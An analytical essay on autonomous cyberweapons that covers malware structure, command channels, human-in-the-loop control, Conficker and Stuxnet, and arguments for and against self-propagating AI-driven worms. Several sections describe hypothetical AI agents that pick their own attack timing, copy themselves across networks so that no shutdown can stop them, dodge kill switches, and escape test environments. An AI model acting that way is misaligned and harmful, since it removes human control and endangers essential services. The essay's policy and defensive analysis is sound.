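# Autonomous cyberweapons: speed, human control and whether self-propagating malware should be permitted

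## What an autonomous cyberweapon is and how it differs from a remotely operated one

An autonomous cyberweapon is software built to cause harm or disruption that selects its targets or actions after release without a human decision at each step. In most hacking by states, by contrast, a person steers the intrusion over a network, reads the results and sends the next command. Governments, lawyers and security researchers disagree over whether a state may let software make these decisions, and above all whether it may release a weapon that copies itself from one computer to the next. Some would permit such weapons, some would prohibit them, and others would allow them under limits. They disagree partly because people on all sides use "autonomous" and "cyberweapon" in different senses.

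### The parts of a cyberweapon

Malware is software written to act on a computer against its owner's wishes. Krzyzanowski (2025), in *Malware*, classifies it separately by how it spreads and by what it does once installed. A program can spread as a virus and then act as ransomware, which locks the owner's files until somebody pays.

Herr (2014), in *PrEP*, similarly divides a cyberweapon into a propagation method, an exploit and a payload. The propagation method gets the code into the target, for instance through an infected USB stick or an email attachment. The exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. The payload produces the intended effect, such as deleting documents. Herr counts a spy carrying a USB stick as propagation, so a weapon can have a propagation method and still be unable to copy itself. A worm, by contrast, is malware that copies itself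 from machine to machine without a person starting each copy.

Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, point out that a cyberweapon works only while the flaw it exploits still exists, and software makers repair flaws all the time. Attackers therefore build their weapons in modules. Reinhold and Reuter (2021) describe weapons whose makers can join an existing payload to a new exploit when the old one stops working. An operator with a working connection to the weapon can replace the exploit during an operation, while a conventional worm with no connection has only the exploits it was released with.

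### One intrusion, from entry to effect

Security analysts usually describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a checklist of steps that researchers at the arms company Lockheed Martin drew up. In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) use a six-step version and warn that real operations are less orderly. A person has something to decide at every step.

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker studies possible victims, their staff and their machines. Someone has to settle who the target is, unless the plan is to infect anyone who happens to be vulnerable.
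2. Weaponisation. The attacker joins an exploit to a payload. This fixes what the weapon will do. It also commits the exploit, since using one may reveal it to defenders.
3. Delivery. The code reaches its first machine through an email, a doctored website, a USB stick or a supplier's software update. With a conventional worm, sending it may be the last decision that a person makes.
4. Command and control. The code opens a line back to the attacker. Anyone reading the reports can still call the operation off.
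5. Pivoting. The intrusion moves from the first machine, which is often of little interest, to others. An operator can choose each one. Spreading everywhere saves the trouble of choosing but makes discovery more likely.
6. Action on the objective. This may be theft, encryption or destruction. Beforehand the attacker can check the machine's name, its files and its place in the network, and then give the order or withhold it.

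Some of these choices require knowledge that hackers lack. Buchanan and colleagues recount how Chinese hackers got into networks holding plans for the C-17, an American military cargo aircraft, but could not tell which of thousands of files mattered. They hired an aviation expert in Canada, who went through lists of file names and marked the ones worth stealing.

Other choices are easy to program in advance. When Russian attackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, they took over the control systems and clicked the circuit breakers open by hand, with a separate operator for each substation. Video of the attack suggests they were partly working it out as they went. A year later they used CRASHOVERRIDE, malware whose core module could find the breaker controls and switch them automatically.

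In the second attack, people still made the decision, but they made it earlier, when the programmers wrote the rules for finding and switching breakers. The drawback is that a programmer knows less about the machines the code will reach than an operator who is looking at them. Reinhold and Reuter note that a piece of code's effects depend on the system it lands in, where conditions are hard to predict.

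An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, is a deeper change because it can decide for itself how and when to attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe a hypothetical example. A state gives the agent a single instruction, to disrupt another country's elections. The agent finds the electoral commission's network, breaks in and reads the stolen documents. It works out from them that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, so it wipes the servers and backups eight days before polling day. Nobody chose that date, either at the time or in advance. With CRASHOVERRIDE, an investigator could at least hope to find the rule in the code and ask who wrote it.

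### Long arms and long legs

Remotely operated malware waits for instructions from a human operator, who sends them and receives reports over a network link called the command channel. The operator controls the malware through this channel, but defenders can find and cut it.

Much of the history of malware consists of attackers trying to keep this link open while defenders try to block it. In the late 1990s, Russian hackers who broke into American government laboratories built fixed channels into their code, which are easy to block once someone discovers them. The Conficker worm of 2008 generated 250 new possible contact addresses every day so that defenders could not block them all in advance. In later versions, infected machines could also pass orders to one another. By 2015, a Russian group was hiding instructions inside photographs on a public website, and its malware collected them only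 during office hours, when the traffic would blend in with ordinary work. Buchanan and colleagues, who describe these cases, present channel design as a trade-off between speed, stealth and resilience.

Remote control is harder across an air gap, which is the separation of a network from the internet and other outside networks. Operators of sensitive plants and military systems rely on air gaps. Attackers have crossed them with infected USB drives that carry commands in and copied files out, but this method works only when somebody happens to move the drive, so it is far too slow for steering malware.

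Malware can also operate without a command channel. Buchanan and colleagues give the Morris worm of 1988 as an early example. A command channel would have slowed the worm's spread and made its author easier to identify, but without one he had no control over it. They expect attackers to drop the channel only where they can reliably automate the essential steps. Spies need some way to send stolen documents back, and even saboteurs may want a channel in case the code meets a situation it has no rule for.

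A remotely operated cyberweapon lets its owner act on a distant target, but it needs people and equipment for as long as the operation lasts, including servers, relays and staff to read the reports. An autonomous cyberweapon can travel to the target, spread, remain there and act without a link home, so nearly all of the work is done before release. After that, very little restrains it, since, as Dubber and Lazar observe, a runaway robot eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition and software has no such limit.

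Many real weapons have some of each. Conficker spread by itself and also took orders.

### Spreading and choosing are separate properties

A weapon can spread by itself without making sophisticated choices, and vice versa. The table therefore sorts software both by whether it copies itself and by how much it leaves to be decided after release.

| | Little left for the software to choose | Much left for the software to choose |
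|---|---|---|
| **Does not copy itself** | TRISIS, malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 | The programs in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge |
| **Copies itself** | The Morris worm of 1988 | The AI-driven worm of June 2026 |

TRISIS attacked the safety system that shuts a plant down in an emergency. According to Reinhold and Reuter, attackers apparently placed it in the network by hand, and its makers built it for fully manual operation. The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs competed to find and exploit flaws in practice software. These contest entries had a great deal to work out but did not need to copy themselves, and the same could be true of a weapon. The Morris worm spread by fixed methods and did not assess the machines it reached. The AI-driven worm described in Schneier's *AI Worm* (2026) can generate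 a variety of attacks as it spreads, and it has no central point that a defender could take offline.

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is hard to classify as either autonomous or remotely operated. It picked out particular industrial controllers and left others alone, which resembles choosing, but it did so by comparing each one with a configuration its developers had written into the code.

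A weapon's ability to copy itself and its ability to choose its own actions carry different risks. Copying makes even a simple weapon hard to recall and hard to confine to its target, while a weapon that chooses its own actions is hard to predict even on a single machine. A rule limited to worms would not cover an agent that never copies itself, and a rule limited to AI would not cover the Morris worm.

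### In, on and out of the loop

Military lawyers describe human control by the person's place in the weapon's cycle of decision and action, called the "loop". With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without human approval or supervision.

In the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, human operators were in the loop at every breaker. A human on the loop, who supervises a weapon that acts by itself, needs to know what the weapon is doing and have both a way to stop it and enough time to do so. A weapon that travels far without a communication channel to its operators allows none of this unless its makers build in a kill switch, which can stop malware after release. Reinhold and Reuter report that kill switches are rare in the malware that analysts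 have examined, because defenders can find them fairly easily and use them.

A single operation can combine different degrees of autonomy. A commander might approve the target network, let a worm spread inside it unsupervised, and require a human order to trigger the payload. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which step is meant.

Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet's operators could interact with it once it was behind the air gap at Natanz. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, write that the operators could not. Reinhold and Reuter say that it had an indirect channel, through the portable computers of contractors with legitimate access to the plant. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because Reinhold and Reuter also found no function in the code for disabling Stuxnet on infected controllers. Information may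 therefore have passed in and out without giving anyone the power to stop an attack under way.

### How old is autonomy?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, says in Undark's 2018 article *Forget Killer Robots* that "cyber systems have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself". He counts software as autonomous if it acts without a person directing it, as every worm does. The 2017 blog post *It was always worms* similarly claims that all leading state cyber tools can already operate autonomously, but it offers little evidence. It compares future malware to ants, which build complex structures with no central command.

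Others require more before they call a weapon autonomous, or at least highly autonomous. Buchan and Tsagourias treat autonomy as a continuum. At the low end they put weapons that follow pre-established algorithms and scenarios, or that humans authorise or supervise. At the high end they put weapons that learn, adapt to a changing environment and have no contact with a human after launch. They call Stuxnet a good example of the high end. It meets the no-contact criterion, with a possible exception for the contractors' computers, but fits the learning criterion badly. Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory distinguished the two criteria when he told Undark that existing malware was "quite autonomous, although not quite intelligent".

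Scharre's usage seems right for questions about control, because if nobody can intervene, it hardly matters to the owner of an infected computer how sophisticated the code was. But his usage groups the Morris worm with an AI agent. Before release, a patient expert can read a simple worm's rules and say roughly what it will do, which is much harder for a system that plans as it runs. Buchan and Tsagourias caution that no autonomous weapon is entirely independent of humans, because people still program it and decide to deploy it.

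### What counts as a cyberweapon

There is even less agreement on what counts as a weapon. The Tallinn Manual, a study of the law of cyber warfare that independent experts wrote for NATO's cyber defence centre, counts a tool as a weapon if its design, use or intended use makes it capable of injuring or killing people, or of damaging or destroying objects. Herr also requires destructive effects but accepts digital ones. NotPetya, the Russian malware of 2017, scrambled the part of the disk that a computer needs to start and included no way to unscramble it. It is plainly a weapon by Herr's definition, but its status under the Tallinn Manual depends on whether a computer that no longer starts counts as a damaged object.

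Other definitions are narrower still. In their survey of the field, Reinhold and Reuter cite Sommer and Brown, who base their definition on ordinary arms. It requires that the user can control the weapon's release, reasonably forecast its effects, and use it without harming himself, his friends or innocent third parties. Read strictly, this excludes any worm that escapes its makers' control, however much it destroys. Hatch, also cited in the survey, requires the capacity to cause mass casualties at a single time and place, which would exclude almost everything that states are known to have used.

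Reinhold and Reuter object that most definitions of a cyberweapon depend on what the attacker intended or what damage followed, while an export official or arms inspector has to decide before anyone has used the tool. They propose seven technical indicators instead, including how the code spreads, how far built-in rules replace human decisions, and whether anyone can stop it. In three past cases, the method classed Stuxnet and TRISIS as weapons but not Emotet, although US authorities had ranked Emotet among the most costly and destructive malware they faced. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that three famous cases only illustrate the method and don't test it, and they leave the final threshold to each state's laws and politics.

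Emotet also shows why any line between cyberweapons and other malware will be hard to maintain. Criminals often used it only to get in, then loaded other code to do the damage. A state's espionage tool can work the same way. It falls outside most of the definitions while it only copies documents, but its operator can send it a destructive payload a month later.

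## The case for weapons that spread and decide for themselves

Supporters of permitting autonomous cyberweapons argue that a weapon that has to wait for orders cannot do its job against some targets. They give four reasons: automated defences act before a distant operator can respond, some targets have no link to the outside world, defenders can find and cut a command channel, and skilled operators are few. Each reason justifies a different kind of independence, and only some justify a weapon that copies itself.

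### Speed

The argument from speed has two premises. Defenders leave the first response to software, which reacts as soon as it recognises an attack. An operator in another country takes longer to read a report and choose a reply. If both premises hold, a weapon that has to wait for instructions whenever it meets resistance will usually lose, so its owner has to let it make some decisions itself.

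Good evidence supports the first premise. Keith Alexander, a former head of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told a Senate committee in 2015 that the Defense Department had 15,000 separate networks to protect and that repairing their flaws by hand took months. "The humans should be out of the loop," he said (Scharre, *Army of None*, 2018). *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop that NATO researchers held on the same idea in 2017.

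Eric Messinger, who writes on law and human rights, argues in Just Security's *Is it Possible to Ban Autonomous Weapons in Cyberwar?* that offensive autonomous systems "may well be unavoidable". He reasons that events in a war between computers can move too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. Defence must therefore rely on automatic routines, and already does so more than offence. Attackers will want autonomy to beat these defences, and may eventually have no other practical option.

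He then uses this to argue against a ban. If attackers need autonomy to succeed, forbidding it would give defenders a large advantage, which he expects to be unstable. It would in effect ban cyberwar, which nobody expects states to give up. Campaigners against "killer robots" would have to exempt software, and then explain why a state may kill with autonomous malware but not with an autonomous drone.

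Messinger uses the Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. The definition doesn't require the weapon to copy itself, so his argument, if it works, supports only letting weapons decide for themselves. It also depends on a prediction about automated defences, whose speed matters only after they notice an intruder. An operator who spends months inside a network unnoticed has little need for speed. Speed matters most once the defenders are alert, and a few rules written in advance may be enough then, without an agent that makes its own plans. Anyone who wants fewer cyberattacks might welcome the advantage a ban would give defenders. Messinger argues that belligerents would find the restraint hard to accept, which is more relevant to whether a ban would last than to whether it would be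 a good thing.

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave Scharre a narrower, defensive version of the speed argument. Work would let a machine choose targets when everyone approaching is an enemy, and he put cyberwar in that class along with missile defence. His model was Aegis, the system that lets American warships shoot down incoming missiles automatically. On this view software could decide by itself to hack back, which means answering a cyberattack by attacking the computers from which it appears to come. (Bradford Tousley, a more junior official, told Scharre that he saw a role for autonomy only in defence.)

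The comparison with missiles is the weak point, because a missile flying at a ship belongs to the attacker, but a computer sending hostile traffic may belong to a bystander whose machine the attacker has taken over. Scharre warns that hacking back can draw in such third parties. Work himself described a related danger, that a counterattack might disable a control system on an aircraft and crash it, although nobody had decided to shoot it down. He thought automated safeties and human oversight could keep the risk manageable. When Scharre wrote, no case of automated hacking back was publicly known, so neither side could point to experience.

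Official language has since moved closer to Work's position. The cyber strategy that the White House released on 6 March 2026 promises to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this sentence as a shift towards using agents for offensive disruption as well as defence. The sentence does not specify which actions, if any, a person would have to approve.

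### Reach

Some of the most valuable targets are on air-gapped networks, where an operator outside cannot steer code at any useful speed. The code therefore has to travel without guidance and carry everything the mission requires. This is why Scharre calls autonomy "essential" to weapons that must work on closed networks. He cites the security company Symantec, which said the key computer in the Stuxnet attack probably had no outgoing internet connection, so the makers put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself.

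The air-gap argument supports letting a weapon travel on its own and act on arrival, but it gives much less support to letting the weapon pick its own target. Scharre compares Stuxnet to a homing munition, because people chose the target and the software carried out the attack. A state that knows its target well can make most of the decisions in advance. If the state knows only that something valuable lies behind the gap, the weapon has to survey the network and work out what to attack. The air gap alone does not justify giving a weapon that much more discretion, since the state could also wait until its spies know more.

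### Persistence

Sabotage often requires a weapon to wait in place for the right moment, and the longer it waits, the more likely defenders are to find and cut its command channel. To work when it is needed, the weapon must be able to stay hidden and act even if that channel is gone.

Alessandro Guarino, of the Italian firm StudioAG, described such a weapon in a paper for a conference at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The paper appears in NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings* (2013), although *Army of None* dates the conference to 2015. Guarino's agent keeps an internal model of the network around it, including the threats from defenders. It searches for flaws and writes its own exploits. It plans its path by building a tree of possible routes to its target as it goes. Guarino expects it to last longer inside a network than the most persistent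 intrusions of the time, because it can anticipate and react to countermeasures.

He extends the idea to swarms, in which many simple agents share what they learn. A central server often controls a conventional network of infected machines, and defenders can disable that server. A swarm has no central server, so defenders would have to find and remove each agent separately.

All of this was a forecast, and Guarino called the subject highly speculative. In 2013 he knew of no true autonomous agent. Even Stuxnet did not meet his definition, because it had no model of its surroundings and could not learn.

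Guarino also saw that independence makes command difficult. A commander would want to fix the targets precisely in advance, partly to stay within the law, but would also be tempted to let the agent attack targets of opportunity. In a later position paper, *Internal Architecture for Software Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Guarino is firmer about keeping control. He writes that nobody will deploy such an agent without some means of controlling it. The agent will need to receive fresh intelligence, new objectives or an order to destroy itself.

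This concession weakens the argument, because defenders can look for a link that can carry a self-destruct order, and perhaps imitate it. An agent could reduce this exposure, though not remove it, by working while the link is closed and obeying orders whenever it opens. The need for persistence is therefore a reason to build a weapon that can work without its operator for a time, but not one that its operator can never reach.

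### Labour

Directing an intrusion takes up skilled people's time, as it did in Ukraine in 2015, when the attackers opened circuit breakers by hand. If such people are scarce and software can do a growing share of their work, a state that wants to run more operations has to delegate to the software.

David Brumley, whose company built the program Mayhem, told Scharre that the shortage of security experts was his chief concern. Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016 by finding flaws in software and either repairing or exploiting them. Brumley rated it about as skilled as a competent professional just out of college, far below the best human hackers. He was thinking mainly of defence, but he saw no difference between the technology for repairing a flaw and that for exploiting it, so short-staffed attackers would benefit too.

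The saving is greatest where an attack must be tailored to its victim. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* lists lower marginal costs for tailored attacks among the gains for offence. Scharre gives an early example. Researchers trained a neural network to write tweets that would entice particular people to click on malicious links. It did roughly as well as people doing the work by hand, and could target large numbers of people at once. Guarino's 2013 paper adds that an agent that gathers its own intelligence needs far less preparation from its owner.

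States have long been interested in operating on this scale. Messinger cites a *Washington Post* report on TURBINE, an NSA system for managing "potentially millions of implants", meaning malware that an agency places on other people's computers. No agency could assign a person to each implant. Messinger leaves open whether TURBINE would count as autonomous or only automated.

The shortage of operators is a good reason to let software do routine work, but a poor reason to remove supervision, because one person can oversee many agents over an ordinary communications link and approve only the important steps, such as changing targets or releasing a destructive payload. Each agent gets less supervision as the number of agents grows, but a commander with too few people to choose every password to try may still have enough to decide whether to turn off a power station.

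### Which of these arguments need a worm

A weapon does not need to copy itself to act quickly, since software can make fast decisions on a single machine. Saving labour is only a weak reason for self-copying, because an attacker can start thousands of separate intrusions from its own servers without letting any of them spread. A worm does, however, save the cost of running those servers.

A better argument for self-spreading weapons is that they can reach isolated targets. An attacker who does not know whose laptop or USB stick will cross the air gap improves the odds by infecting many of them. Once inside, the code may have to pass through several machines before it finds its target. It could delete itself from each machine as it moves on, but then a single failure would end the mission.

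A weapon that copies itself is also harder to remove, because other copies survive when defenders clean one machine. Dubber and Lazar describe this advantage even though they regard these weapons as a catastrophic risk. They write that an AI model in a single data centre is as fragile as a single robot, but that cutting one link or seizing one computer will not stop it once it has spread copies across the world's networks. The weapon's owner might want this resilience, but it could also make the weapon hard to recall.

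Both arguments justify some copying, but neither gives a state a reason to release a worm that goes on infecting unrelated computers. Spare copies serve their purpose inside the target's network, and a weapon that crosses an air gap has no need to spread further once it arrives.

### Conficker and the pace of human updates

The Conficker worm is the best-documented example of how depending on people limits a self-spreading program. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. Four weeks later, the first version of Conficker began infecting computers whose owners had not installed the patch. A second version, in late December, could also spread by USB stick. Scharre gives an estimate of 8 to 15 million infected computers at one point.

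Conficker spread without anyone directing it, and its contact with its authors was largely automatic too. Every infected machine used the same formula to generate a daily list of addresses to contact. The authors could run the formula themselves, register a few of those addresses and leave new code there for the machines to collect. The worm accepted only code with the right cryptographic signature, and presumably only the authors held the key. It could therefore gain new capabilities only after a person had written the code, signed it and put it online.

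Once defenders had worked out the formula, they could produce the same list and buy the addresses first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) gives a chronology from inside ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system. At first the firm Support Intelligence registered about 500 addresses a day, largely at its own expense. On 3 February 2009 ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft and the companies that run endings such as .com met in Atlanta and agreed to work together to block the addresses.

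Conficker's creators responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, spread across more than a hundred national and other top-level domains. But researchers found the starting date, 1 April 2009, in the code. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the defenders had less than three weeks to organise cooperation with over 100 countries. Some national registries refused to act without a court order, but the defenders still blocked most of the domains they needed to.

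In *Army of None*, Scharre argues that the worm's fundamental weakness was that its creators could update it only at human speed. They often released a new version within weeks of a successful countermeasure, which was fast for programmers but gave defenders just enough time to hold meetings and persuade registries to help. If new versions had appeared every few hours, an alliance of volunteers in a hundred countries could hardly have kept up.

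Scharre also writes that the alliance eventually brought Conficker under control, but this is true only of the command channel. The Rendon Group found that Conficker's creators had upgraded nearly a million machines despite the blocking, and that millions of others still carried older versions. The defenders considered their greatest success to be keeping the creators from controlling the infected machines, and their greatest failure to be their inability to clean those machines. Piscitello adds that blocking addresses "does not scale", since the creators could always add more.

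This record is encouraging for supporters of autonomy. A worm that could improve itself would not have needed to collect updates, so defenders would have had no addresses to block. They would have had to clean every infected computer, which they failed to do with Conficker. Such a worm seemed remote when Scharre was writing. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, told him that the arrival of software able to write new code towards a goal was about as predictable as time travel. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) now describes an experimental worm that generates its own attack strategies for the machines it encounters, so future worms may not need the outside updates that Conficker relied on.

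### Retaliation by a state that has been cut off

States may also want autonomous weapons because they fear being attacked first. Dubber and Lazar, who are critics of such weapons, describe this motive using the term "dead hand" from nuclear strategy. A cyber dead hand would retaliate without human input if an attack had destroyed a state's leadership or cut the state off from cyberspace. An enemy could no longer hope to avoid retaliation by striking the leaders or the cables first, because weapons already in its power grid would act without an order. Dubber and Lazar expect the idea to appeal particularly to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear forces.

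Automatic retaliation requires more independence than any of the four arguments above. The weapon has to be in place during peacetime, keep working without a link to its owner and decide by itself that a war has begun. Its main evidence would be the loss of contact, which has many possible causes, including a damaged cable or a defender who has found the command channel and cut it. If the weapon mistook one of these for a first strike, it might start the war its owner hoped to deter.

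Another difficulty is that a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, but every detail the owner reveals helps the enemy find the weapon or repair the flaw it uses. Even if the owner reveals nothing, a weapon with no link to its owner will stop working as software makers repair flaws, unless it can find new exploits for itself, as Guarino's agent would. An owner who wants a reliable dead hand is therefore pushed towards a weapon that finds its own exploits, which is the least predictable kind.

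Dubber and Lazar object that these incentives push states to field such agents as soon as they can, even before fully testing them, and that the resulting arms race makes a loss of control more likely. A dead hand starts to deter attacks once the enemy believes in it, which may be long before anyone knows whether it works properly. The owner also cannot test it fully without attacking another country's power grid. Supporters could reply that the owner has strong reason to be careful, because an accidental attack would provoke the retaliation it fears. That reply is much less plausible for a state that expects an attack next month than for one with years to prepare.

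## The case for prohibiting them

Most of the arguments for prohibiting autonomous cyberweapons come from people who have not asked for a ban, and the arguments do not all support the same prohibition. These people fear that a state could lose control of such a weapon, that automatic counterattacks could start a war, that criminals and enemies will reuse whatever code a state releases, and that nobody will be held responsible for the harm.

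### Losing control of a weapon that needs no supplies

Dubber and Lazar make the most developed argument for prohibition. They compare losing control of a robot to an industrial accident, because a runaway robot stops when its supplies run out. An AI agent that attacks computer networks needs no supplies and could continue as long as it had machines to run on.

An autonomous agent might also copy itself, either because its makers programmed it to or because it discovered that spare copies help it finish its task. Engineers can already split a large AI model into pieces, run them on computers in different places and store each piece more than once. An agent built this way could lose several machines, shift the work to others and plant new copies to replace the lost ones. It could also stay inactive most of the time. With billions of potentially vulnerable devices online, defenders might never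 know whether they had found every piece.

Dubber and Lazar also argue that military agents are likely to specialise in attacking electricity, fuel and water. States already use cyber operations to threaten such infrastructure, because cutting off essential services puts pressure on a government. A military agent that got loose could therefore be more dangerous than a criminal's agent built to steal passwords, since it would have the skills to shut down a city's water supply.

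They conclude that losing control of such an agent could be catastrophic, by which they mean an event of low or unknown probability that causes enormous losses. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 is at the lower end of their scale. This would not require a superintelligent AI. They reported in 2025 that existing AI tools could already carry out nearly every stage of an intrusion separately. No planner could yet reliably direct the whole operation and choose the final action, and they considered that a problem of integration. In the worst case, removing a rogue agent completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

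The claim that software needs no supplies is only partly right. A cyberweapon uses up exploits much as a gun uses up ammunition. A simple worm can run on ordinary hardware but eventually runs out of exploits. An agent that finds its own exploits can replace them, but it needs a large AI model, and most infected computers lack the powerful processors to run one. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a model across distant machines is slow and uses a lot of bandwidth, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. They also suggest that the agent could install itself in full only where there is spare hardware, such as an idle cluster of graphics processors, and leave tiny loaders elsewhere. This would make the agent harder to notice, but defenders would have far fewer places to search for full copies.

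AI agents could be dangerous even if, as critics might say, they are too brittle to survive without supervision, especially when defenders feed them misleading data. A brittle weapon can fail by attacking the wrong network. Dubber and Lazar also argue that a network is an easier environment for an agent than a battlefield, since its traffic follows published protocols and comes with labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that could not adapt, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.

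The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of how an agent would go rogue. Dubber and Lazar mention a deployment that goes wrong and an escape from the developer's test environment, but give little detail about either. An agent that loses contact with its owner might finish its mission or do nothing. However, the argument does not require the agent to turn against its makers. An agent ordered by a state to keep an enemy's power grid offline could do terrible damage by following its orders if it never learned that the war had ended.

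### Whether Dubber and Lazar want a ban

Proposed responses to autonomous cyberweapons include counter-proliferation, defensive research and sturdier infrastructure. Under these proposals, states should not leak advanced hacking tools or give them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that can attack networks. Defensive research would look for ways to detect an agent by its unusual behaviour, corrupt the data it relies on, or lure it into decoy systems. Operators of power and water systems should divide their networks into segments, keep manual controls, and maintain non-digital backups of critical records.

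They treat a ban as an alternative to these measures and reject it. They doubt that anyone could verify or enforce it, and they worry that it would make defenders complacent and draw money away from defence.

Someone who favours prohibition can accept their account of the danger but disagree with this last step. Defensive research and backups mostly limit the damage after somebody has built the weapon, and counter-proliferation assumes that some states will have it. Only a ban targets the states that would build it first. The worry that a ban would lead to complacency is also not very strong, since armies still train for chemical attacks even though chemical weapons are illegal.

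Supporters of prohibition also have to explain why safeguards would not be enough. Scharre points out that a software kill switch is open to the same bugs, hacking and unexpected interactions as any other software, and that a machine out of communication cannot receive the order to stop. He was writing about swarms of robots, but the problem is worse for a weapon that copies itself, because every copy has to shut down. If one in a thousand keeps running, it may be able to start the spread again. An expiry date built into the code works without a message, but it still has to work on every copy.

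### Flash cyberwar

A second argument is that a conflict between automated systems could escalate out of control before people can intervene. Scharre calls this a "flash cyberwar." He takes the idea from the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to the market and to one another.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that military systems could produce a "flash conflict" without any malfunction, just as flash crashes can occur when each program follows its own logic correctly. The paper gives the example of a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40. Two online booksellers used software that set prices automatically, and the two programs together raised the price to more than $23 million before anybody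 noticed. The paper also warns that a third party might trigger a flash conflict on purpose.

In cyberspace, the most likely cause of accidental escalation is automatic hacking back, since each state's software could treat the other's counterattack as a new attack and strike back. Patrick Lin, an ethicist at California Polytechnic State University, warned at the United Nations in 2015 that "autonomous cyber weapons could automatically escalate a conflict". He probably said this at a side event on 9 October, since UNIDIR's *Cyber and autonomous weapons* (2015) lists him as a panellist. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, alleged that an NSA programme called MonsterMind might come to include an automatic counterstrike, and that a mistake by the programme could lead to an accidental war.

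Scharre put the comparison with trading to Bradford Tousley of DARPA. Tousley called it a "great analogy" but was not worried about physical weapons, because even a hypersonic weapon takes 20 minutes to cover 700 miles, which gives people time to react. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where a bad event can happen in milliseconds. Scharre agrees that physical war is unlikely to spiral out of control in seconds, but he calls a flash cyberwar "a real possibility".

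War differs from the stock market because an exchange can halt trading for everyone, while nobody can halt both sides' weapons. American stock exchanges halt all trading temporarily if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7 or 13 per cent in a day, and close for the day if it falls by 20 per cent. Since 2012, they have also paused trading for five minutes in any share whose price stays outside a set band for more than fifteen seconds. On one day in August 2015, these rules stopped trading more than 1,200 times. Crashes still begin, but the exchange can limit the damage. In a war, a state can pause its own software but not its enemy's, so pausing may leave it exposed.

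In other respects, the comparison with the stock market overstates the danger. Trading programs can all buy or sell immediately on the same exchange, but software that hacks back can seriously damage only systems for which it has a working exploit, and reaching an important system usually takes preparation. The cycle of retaliation also continues only if both sides keep responding, so either state can end it by not retaliating. And if only the cyberweapons are automated, a person still has to order the first missile strike. Scharre responds to this last point that leaders may not believe an attack was accidental, or may have suffered too much to care whether it was.

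Robert Work, who would allow automatic counterattacks, expected a person to act as "the ultimate circuit breaker", but Scharre regards human oversight at these speeds as an illusion of safety. Even if he is right, the argument supports only a ban on automatic retaliation, because a weapon like Stuxnet carries out one planned act of sabotage and does not exchange attacks with another program.

### Capture and reuse

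A cyberweapon can leave a working copy in the victim's hands, unlike a missile, which destroys itself on impact. Scharre calls Stuxnet an "open-source weapon" because researchers can study its code online and adapt it. Its makers encrypted the parts that did the damage, but analysts still worked out what those parts did. The flaws it used have since been fixed, but Scharre says its design already serves as a blueprint for later weapons.

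Autonomy increases what an enemy can learn from a cyberweapon. The operator of a remotely controlled weapon can withhold the payload until it is needed, but a weapon that must work across an air gap has to carry all of its components. If it also copies itself, the owner of every machine it infects gets the whole weapon.

Captured weapons can remain useful after the flaws they exploit become known, which weakens the reply that they go out of date. Conficker infected millions of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, so Vignard goes too far when she writes that an exploit for an unknown flaw becomes worthless once somebody announces, discovers or uses it. She also describes how a group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, an exploit that a government agency had developed, and how it then became part of WannaCry.

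EternalBlue is better evidence against hoarding exploits of any kind than for prohibiting autonomous cyberweapons, though supporters of prohibition often cite it first. The Shadow Brokers obtained it from a government's secret stockpile, and a ban on releasing autonomous weapons would not have prevented the leak. Even a ban on possessing them might not have, because the government could still have kept the exploit for human operators to use by hand.

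The argument is more persuasive for AI agents. Dubber and Lazar warn that somebody who obtained an agent's model weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, could rebuild it without the original system. A stolen model that can find new flaws may remain useful for years, whereas a stolen exploit loses value as people install the patch. The model's owner could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the malware contact it, but then the weapon would depend on a command channel again.

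### Nobody to answer for the harm

In a statement to a UN meeting on lethal autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2014) argued that such weapons could leave nobody accountable. Commanders could not prevent a robot's actions if they could not foresee them, and they could not punish the robot afterwards. Suing the programmer or manufacturer would probably not help much, because American law generally gives defence contractors immunity and many victims of war lack both the money and the access to bring a case.

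Human Rights Watch was discussing physical weapons. Malware adds a difficulty, since victims may not know which country released it, let alone which officer.

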